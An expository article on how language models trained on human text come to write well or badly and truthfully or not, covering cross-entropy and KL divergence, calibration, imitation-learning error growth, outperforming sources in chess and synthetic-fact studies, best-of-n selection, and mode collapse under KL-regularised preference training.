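# Output quality and truthfulness of language models trained to imitate human text

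## How a language model learns from human text

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such networks, and they write by repeatedly picking a small piece of text according to those estimates. Training has two parts. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text, most of it written by people, and produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The two parts reward different things, which affects both how well a model writes and whether what it writes is true.

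### Tokens and prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use a toy alphabet to show how developers build the list of tokens. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On a large collection of text, the same procedure expands about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words get their own token.

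Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence or essay, so a network that predicts only the next token also defines a distribution over complete texts. Training uses a very large amount of text. For example, Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

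### The loss and what minimises it

During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text. The loss for that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The average loss over all the text is the cross-entropy loss. Training lowers this average through many small changes to the network's parameters.

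Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of text contains the words "The capital of Australia is" many times. Canberra, the right answer, follows in 60% of cases, Sydney in 30% and Melbourne in 10%. Three models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Share in the text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
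| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy loss | | 0.970 | 1.262 | 0.898 |

For model A, the sum is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.386 + 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.970. Model B is the most truthful of the three but has the highest loss. Model C has the lowest possible loss because it reproduces the writers' errors at the same rate the writers made them.

Even model C's loss is above zero, because nobody can predict with certainty which city the next writer will name. This floor is the entropy of the text. Whatever a model loses beyond it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p for the shares in the text and q for the model's probabilities:

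KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) = −Σ p log q − (−Σ p log p) = loss − entropy

Model A's divergence is therefore 0.072 and model B's 0.364. Training can change q but not p, so the entropy stays constant and any fall in the loss is an equal fall in the divergence. Baptista and colleagues extend the argument from one word to whole texts. The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence between the two distributions over texts splits into one next-token term for each position. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states the same result as a theorem and separates the divergence that remains after training into a part from imperfect optimisation and a part from the limits of what the network can represent.

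The model is therefore trained to match the full distribution of its training text. The loss formula does not measure whether a sentence is good or whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. If one love poem in a thousand is memorable, the model with the lowest loss writes a memorable one about once in a thousand attempts. The model also cannot ignore the rarer things people write, because the loss grows without limit as the probability it assigns to a word that does occur approaches zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the network is trained only on examples of fluent language.

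Developers influence p through their choice of text, which is how judgements of quality enter pretraining. They filter out harmful material and duplicates, and they often rerun training with different proportions of prose, code and mathematics to see which mixture scores best.

### What post-training rewards

A base model continues a text, and the continuation may or may not include an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base and the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

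The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with answers to imitate. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but it normally counts only the tokens of the answer. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, and it need not be written by people. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models.

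Preference training comes next. Human or AI judges compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the original method a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these verdicts as a score. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write answers of its own and shifts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

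where the reference is the model as it stood before this stage and β sets how strongly training holds the new model near it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, dispenses with the reward model and learns straight from the pairs. Either way the reward is for what judges like. Lambert describes the effect as largely one of style, and truth counts only as far as the judges notice it and care.

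The divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining, averaging over the model's own answers instead of over the text. If model C's probability for Melbourne dropped to zero, its pretraining loss would be infinite. With model C as the reference, the penalty for the same change would be only 0.105 times β. The penalty therefore allows mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many good ones.

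The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the model receives a reward of 1 if a program confirms its answer and 0 otherwise, typically with a KL penalty like the one above. In mathematics, the program compares the answer with a known solution; for code, it runs a set of tests. The objective now rewards correctness directly, but only on tasks that a program can check, which excludes most essays, biographies and advice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the three stages as lessons in form, taste and judgement, with a learned judge scoring the answers in the second stage and a program scoring them in the third.

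The openly documented Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models follow this order, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. Other developers change it. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then a final round that mixed checkable and preference rewards. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nemotron 3 Ultra. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their recipes.

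### Sampling and temperature

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure has to turn them into text. The simplest one draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it. Most systems also have a setting named temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they again add up to one. Applied to model C:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
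|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Low temperature makes model C more truthful, but only because most of the invented writers knew the right answer. If 60% of them had written Sydney, the same setting would have raised the probability of the false answer to 0.78. Temperature changes how strongly the output favours common answers, whether or not they are correct. Baptista and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text, because a less likely first word can lead to a more likely text overall. Checking every possible text is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with length.

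### Fluency, typicality, excellence and truth

Discussions of model output often run together four properties that can come apart. A text is fluent if it is grammatical and hangs together. It is typical if it is the kind of thing people usually write in that place. Excellence is a matter of how well it serves its purpose in the eyes of a discerning reader, and truth of whether its claims match the facts. Consider this sentence, written for the purpose:

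> The Great Wall of China, a testament to human ingenuity, is the only man-made structure visible from the Moon.

The sentence is fluent and typical, including the stock phrase in the middle, but it is also false and stale. Changing the ending to "cannot be seen from the Moon" makes it true but doesn't improve the style. Cutting the stock phrase as well would improve the style without changing the claim.

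Pretraining produces these properties to different degrees. Fluency comes easily, because nearly all human text is fluent and because, as OpenAI notes, spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns that a large enough network learns. Typicality is closest to what the loss measures, though a perfect imitator would also write odd things exactly as often as people do. Pretraining produces truth and excellence only to the extent that they are common in the training text. A widely used chatbot, asked three times for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles that were plausible but wrong.

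### Calibration

A model's probabilities can still be informative about truth. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration although nobody trains for it. If a base model put 70% of its probability on its top answer to a certain class of questions but was right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from that answer would lower the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no change of this kind would lower the loss. Their explanation also assumes that training finds these changes, which partial proofs and experiments support.

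Researchers tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions and mathematics problems. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration much less than direct preference optimisation. The theory predicts this difference, because only supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models, presumably because the model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. The theory applies to questions that resemble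 the training text. If most writers make the same mistake, a model can match the text closely and still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) proposed extending the idea beyond right and wrong answers in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They treat hallucination (plausible false or unsupported statements presented as fact) and homogenisation (texts growing more alike) as forms of one failure, miscalibration. They distinguish four types of miscalibration by what the output should match.

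Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to follow a distribution that the prompt specifies or implies. GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, may say 7 more than 60% of the time. Other models, told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, repeat the figure correctly but fail to produce heads at that rate. Semantic miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, and it includes hallucination. Distributional miscalibration occurs when many answers would be valid but the model gives only a narrow, stereotyped few, such as stories with the same plots. In metacognitive miscalibration, a model estimates its own competence poorly. It answers when it should have looked something up, or uses nearly a thousand tokens to add 2 and 3.

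Hu and colleagues call the framework diagnostic rather than causal, and they do not claim that miscalibration is the only cause of these failures. They accept that the types overlap, since an invented legal citation is both semantic and metacognitive. They also consider the objection that the four problems have separate causes, such as gaps in knowledge for hallucination and preference training for lost variety. They reply that treating each problem separately leaves an underlying inability to represent uncertainty in place. This reply comes close to the causal claim they say they are not making, and the evidence for a single cause is thin. Describing the problems in the same terms does not show that fixing overconfidence would make a model's stories more varied.

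The framework is most useful for analyzing any failure by comparing the distribution the model produces with the one it should match. For a trivia question, the facts determine the target distribution. For a short story, someone has to choose the target, and existing human writing is only one option. A model that matched human writing perfectly would have no distributional miscalibration by that standard, but it would write dull stories as often as people do.

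## Why an accurate imitator writes as well as its sources, and when it does better

Suppose 5% of the stories people write in response to a prompt are excellent. A base model that has learned the distribution of those stories perfectly, and samples from it at temperature 1, writes an excellent story 5% of the time. Its stories are therefore as good, on average, as the ones people write.

A real model's output can be worse than its sources, because small errors may build up over a long text. It can also be better if a prompt steers the model towards skilled writers, a low sampling temperature removes mistakes that few writers make, or a judge picks the best of several drafts.

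### Sampling from many writers

Training text comes from a great many people. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe what an accurate imitator learns from them as a mixture:

f̄(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x)

Here x is the text so far and y is a continuation. The term f_i(y|x) is the probability that writer i would continue x with y, and g(i|x) is the probability, given x, that writer i is the one writing. Sampling from the mixture is the same as picking writer i with probability g(i|x) and then sampling a continuation from that writer.

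*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler case in which every writer is equally likely whatever the prompt. It proves that an imitator sampling at temperature 1 never does better than its best source, because the imitator's expected score is the mean of the writers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three writers produce excellent stories 2%, 3% and 10% of the time, the model produces them 5% of the time, half the rate of the best writer.

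Popular accounts often claim instead that models write "the average". *Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, a post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, argues that a model's story reads like the average of all the stories in its training data, and that minimising the average error favours typical cases over exceptional ones.

Some losses, such as squared error, do teach a network to predict averages. If two houses with identical descriptions sold for 100,000 and 300,000, a network trained with squared error predicts 200,000, although neither house sold for that price. A network trained with cross-entropy gives each price half the probability, so a sample is one price or the other. Similarly, if half the stories with a certain opening end in a wedding and half in a funeral, an accurate imitator writes each ending half the time instead of blending them. It also writes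 exceptional stories at the same low rate as they appear in its training text.

Atomic Object makes a stronger point when it notes how much text is mediocre. If little of the training data is well written, few of the model's samples will be well written. This limits how often the model writes well but doesn't limit the quality of any single sample.

Cohen (2023), in *Can Engineered Writing Ever Be Great?*, raises another objection, that a language model by default selects the most common next word, which makes its prose unvaried, and that raising the temperature adds only random variation. Good writers change style for a reason, for example to jolt the reader after a plain stretch. Cohen's description of the default is a description of greedy decoding. An accurate imitator sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the purposeful changes too, because its probabilities depend on everything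 written so far, including the plain stretch. The objection is stronger against real models, whose probabilities are only approximately right, and against temperatures above 1, which raise the odds of unusual words whether or not they suit the passage.

### What a prompt reveals about the writer

The weights g(i|x) change with the prompt because a prompt is evidence about who is writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of writers are skilled and produce excellent stories 32% of the time, while the rest do so 2% of the time. Overall, 5% of stories are excellent. If the prompt is an opening paragraph of a kind that skilled writers produce nine times as often as the others, the probability that the writer is skilled rises from 10% to 50%. If it is a careless opening of a kind that less skilled writers produce nine times as often, the probability falls to about 1%.

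| Opening | Chance that the writer is skilled | Chance of an excellent story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Polished | 50% | 17% |
| Careless | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A typing error in a prompt can therefore lower the quality of the answer even when the meaning is clear, because careless questions and careless answers tend to appear together. Conditioning also has a limit, since even a prompt that made it certain the writer was skilled would raise the chance of an excellent story to only 32%.

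The same applies to subject matter. Cunningham (2023) observes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that people tend to write about what they know, so a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. No single person is expert in both, so the model can beat each of its sources when judged on the whole range of questions. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that every writer is equally likely to respond to any given prompt.

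The benefit depends on who wrote the training text. Cunningham expects poor answers on topics where the most talkative people are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. In 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos by listing them as an astrologer would. Cunningham suggests that some genres of music or art may have the same problem, if the people who produce most of the work are unusually bad at it.

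Supervised fine-tuning more permanently changes the mixture of writers a model imitates, giving extra weight to those who wrote the example answers. Cunningham notes that this improves most benchmark scores but may have a drawback when those writers are paid generalists, because the model then imitates the specialists in its pretraining text less.

Developers can also label each training example by quality. In chess, players' numerical ratings can serve as the labels. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from the position and the ratings of both players, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Training rewards Maia-2 for matching the moves typical of each category, including mistakes. The network uses the same weights at every level, but it turns the rating category into a list of learned numbers that alters how it processes the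 board, so changing the label changes how well it plays.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled the attention heads of the newer Maia-3 one at a time at ratings from 700 to 2500. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of the input. At higher ratings, the choice of move depended more on components deep in the network, especially for tactics such as knight forks. One component near the input contributed about equally at every level. A higher rating label thus makes the network use additional computation, beyond changing how often it chooses a bad move.

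Labels are harder to obtain for stories, where nobody keeps ratings. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents an alternative, a method that infers the quality of each demonstration from the data when the demonstrators' skill is unknown. The tests used one group of demonstrators with expertise between 0.1 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another in which everyone was poor, between 0.05 and 0.15. For both groups, the method performed nearly as well as training on optimal demonstrations alone. The theory behind it requires the data to meet explicit conditions that make it possible to tell which behaviour is better, and a collection of short stories probably doesn't meet them.

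### How small errors build up

A real imitator makes mistakes, and each mistake becomes part of the context for what follows. Robotics researchers ran into this problem before language models were common. They call the general task imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

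The recordings contain only situations that the expert reached. A good driver rarely drifts off the road, so a model that copies good drivers gets few examples of steering back onto it. After one small error, the model may be in a situation unlike those it was trained on, where further errors are more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length. Suppose that the imitator departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, and that no step can cost more than 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

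T² × ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation of how an imitator's loss grows with sequence length. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. At one error per 10,000 steps, the expected loss is then about 0.5 steps in a sequence of 100 and about 48 in a sequence of 1,000, almost a hundred times as much for a sequence ten times as long. An imitator that recovered at once would lose only 0.01 steps in the shorter sequence and 0.1 in the longer one.

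Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger, begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. It then lets the trained model act, records the situations the model gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds these answers to the training data, trains a new model on all of the data, and repeats the cycle. The model therefore learns how the expert would deal with the model's own mistakes.

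With DAgger, the performance gap between the model and the expert grows roughly as u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, u stays small and the gap grows linearly with T. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage. The guarantee also requires an expert who is available throughout training, and the number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to T. For fiction, an author would have to keep supplying the next words of a model's faulty drafts.

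Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert step by step. Training with the logarithmic loss instead brings the distribution over complete sequences close to the expert's. When those distributions are close, the average quality of the results must be close too, whatever their length. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

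8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R the range of the total reward and |Π| the number of candidate models from which training chooses. The length T does not appear.

Several assumptions keep it out:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The candidates must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that log|Π| need not grow with T.
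- The total reward must have a fixed range, as when a reader gives one verdict on a finished story. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T and so does the shortfall.

The version of the theorem for variable experts applies to language, because human writers do not always continue a text in the same way. In this version the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. If the whole text receives a single reward, the number of demonstrations needed still does not grow with the text's length. But if each step receives its own reward, that number can again grow with the square of the length, unless single choices have limited consequences.

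These results are compatible with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert. The theorem allows a separate rule for each step, while the benefit Foster and colleagues describe comes from sharing parameters across steps.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider. The gap did widen in a simple language task, where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex expert as the sequences get longer.

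For language models, the hardest assumption to accept is that some candidate matches the expert exactly, because no network of limited size can represent all human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that errors can build up again. In their examples, the best available model is within a squared distance of ε² from the source, but next-token training selects a model whose squared distance is about ε² × T, up to a constant limit. They proved that every objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. Another statistical method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical. The theorems don't give the size of ε for a particular language model, so they explain why long texts may deteriorate but don't predict how soon.

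### When the majority is right

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. But when there are many sources of varying reliability, the most common answers may be better than any one person's.

Suppose 40% of writers answer a certain kind of question correctly and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, 5% each. The right answer is by far the most common, so a low temperature favours it. If instead 45% of writers share one wrong answer, perhaps a popular misconception, and the remaining 15% are spread over three others, a low temperature favours the shared wrong answer.

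| Chance of the right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Errors shared | 40% | 43% | 0% |

The same share of writers is right in both rows. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which corrects only errors that differ between voters.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with chess. They call it "transcendence" when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of its sources. Their data came from about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained several networks of 50 million parameters to predict the games as text, one character at a time. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The networks were never given the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. To rate the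 networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the chess networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, neither exceeded its sources, as the theory predicts. The gain came mainly from a few positions. When the first network played the weakest Stockfish level, the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment, and that their blunders differ from player to player.

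The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Moves were indeed less varied in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data, and least varied in the 1500 data. This evidence is limited, however, because there were only three data sets and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur often, mostly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that networks of this size cannot get far past 1500 without being shown the board, which would also fit the similar final ratings of the two successful networks.

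Abreu and colleagues distinguished three ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts that each had some of these facts, and trained small language models on paragraphs the experts generated.

In the voting test, each expert got facts wrong independently of the others. With 100 experts who were right about only 20% of the facts, the model's accuracy was more than 80% at temperature 0 but near 20% at temperature 1.

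In the test of specialisation, the experts knew either 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about the subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Specialisation can work even when uninformed writers share a misconception, if informed writers write more about the topic.

The questions in the hardest test required facts that were split among experts. For example, one expert knew who wrote a book and another knew where that author was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training text raised the figure to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. The experts and facts were artificial, so the percentages do not carry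 over to real text, but the experiment shows that a model trained to imitate its sources can give some answers that none of them could have given.

*Ambient LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme result. The researchers had one model generate text at temperatures so high that the output looked like gibberish, then trained a second model only on that output. The training objective corrected for the temperature, and the second model wrote clean English. The researchers could make this correction because they had added the noise themselves and knew its form, whereas nobody knows the form of ordinary human errors.

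The vote is less useful for literary prose than for chess or factual questions. Hundreds of players may face the same opening position, but two novelists almost never write the same paragraph, so no version has a majority. A low temperature favours common wording instead. That removes grammatical slips and odd digressions, but it also removes strong images and surprising turns, because they are rare too.

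### Choosing among several drafts

Selection can preserve rare successes that a vote would discard. Suppose the model writes n stories and a judge picks the best. If each has a 5% chance of being excellent and the judge never errs, the chance that the chosen story is excellent is 1 − 0.95^n. For 16 stories, this is 56%. All of the improvement comes from the judge, since the model is unchanged.

An imperfect judge helps much less than a perfect one. In the table's calculations, the judge approves or rejects each story separately. The final story is then chosen at random from the approved ones, or from all of them if the judge approves none.

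| Judge | 1 story | 16 stories | 64 stories | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Approves 80% of excellent stories and 2% of others | 5% | 43% | 66% | 68% |
| Approves 80% of excellent stories and 20% of others | 5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Approves at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Excellent stories are so rare that even a fairly low rate of false approvals fills the approved pile with ordinary ones. More drafts don't fix this, so a judge who approves 20% of ordinary stories does no better choosing from sixty-four than from sixteen.

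For code, a good set of tests comes close to a perfect judge. Literary prose has no such test, and its readers disagree. Some of that disagreement is noise, which several judges can reduce by voting if their errors differ. Voting would not remove a shared preference for familiar writing. If judges approved 30% of ordinary stories but only 10% of excellent ones because the excellent ones seemed strange, choosing from the approved stories would lower the share of excellent ones from 5% to under 2%.

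Selection can still make a model write better than its sources when people are better at judging writing than at producing it. Cunningham explains this by tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot put into words. In one experiment Cunningham cites, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the summary writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters were told to look for. A summary is also easier to judge than a novel, since the reader can compare it with the original.

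### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that training on human text does not cap a model's abilities at the human level. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Its author only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the page from left to right sees each product first and has to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. More ordinary text poses similar problems. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, which the model has to predict without running it. A poet may spend hours on a verse that a model predicts with a fixed amount of computation per token.

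Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Predicting which error a person will make can take more knowledge than making it, and an actor who reproduces someone's errors isn't necessarily as prone to them. The Maia chess networks are a modest example, since the same weights predict both a beginner's blunders and the moves of strong players.

A model that predicts text better does not necessarily write better. If it predicts a careless writer perfectly, sampling from its predictions produces careless text. Using the greater skill takes something else, such as a different prompt. Cunningham imagines a model that has found a pattern in astronomical records that astronomers have missed. If asked where Venus will be on a given date, the model would answer as an astronomer would, but if given the beginning of an observation record for that date, it would continue with the true position.

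Yudkowsky also calls the training task harder than being a human, and concludes that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed both claims. One objected that a prediction task does not determine what kind of system the training produces. Another pointed out that the tasks people face are not limited to human ability either, so the comparison shows little. Defenders interpreted the claim more narrowly, to mean that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

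The narrow claim is sound, because a model can lower its loss by learning any regularity it has missed. But the reduction may be tiny. Lists of factored numbers make up so little of the world's text that a model able to factor large numbers would have almost the same average loss as one that could not, so a model might never learn the method during training.

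## How preference training and reinforcement learning narrow what a model writes

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole range of human text, while preference training and reinforcement learning reward it for high-scoring answers. When many answers are good, the highest-scoring model often writes only a few of them. This narrowing follows from the training objective, so it would occur even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

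Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers about as varied as people's. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same prompt match or resemble each other. They proved that the model's rate can differ from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the model and target distributions. They also fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with 1.6 to 2.9 times as much repetition as the human answers, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level. More preference data does not bring the same convergence, because preference training can aim for a distribution narrower than human writing.

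### Reward without a penalty

If training only maximised the average reward, the best model would write the highest-scoring answer every time. For example, if one answer scored 0.90 and another 0.89, moving probability from the second to the first would always raise the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that 51% and 49% of judges prefer. The first gets a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises reward never gives the second.

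### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty in the training objective counters this. The quantity to maximise is again

average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

Write r(y) for the reward of answer y and π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. The model that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective for any model π, the reference terms cancel, leaving

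β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same optimum.

An invented example shows what β does. The reference model gives one of three answers, and the rarest has the highest reward:

| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
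| A | 1.0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | about 0% |
| B | 1.1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 0.01% |
| C | 1.2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 99.99% |

At β = 1 the reward has little effect. At β = 0.1 the answers are more evenly spread than in the reference model, because the higher rewards of B and C make up for their rarity. At β = 0.01 the model almost always writes C. The penalty can preserve variety, increase it or nearly eliminate it, depending on the size of β compared with the gaps in reward.

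Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what to write and the reward is evidence that updates it. They credit the KL penalty with keeping the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference model does. In the last column of the table, answer A has a probability of about one in 80 million, so this guarantee has little value to someone who wants varied stories.

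### How small differences in reward become large

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a stricter standard, under which every high-reward answer must have a high probability. They examine the optimum by comparing two answers at a time. The constant Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

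At the optimum, the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards divided by β, which is usually small. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is more than 10^43. Training stops long before the model reaches such a ratio, but every further step moves the model closer to it.

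This matters more for creative work because small gaps in reward often don't reflect real differences in merit. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that developers do not train reward models to recognise that several answers can be equally good. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on subjective preferences between pieces of writing, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the reward models agreed with the human preference in 58.2% of cases, and general-purpose language models acting as judges agreed in 53.9%. A reward gap of 0.1 between two poems is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but when β is small, the optimal policy still strongly favours the higher-scoring poem.

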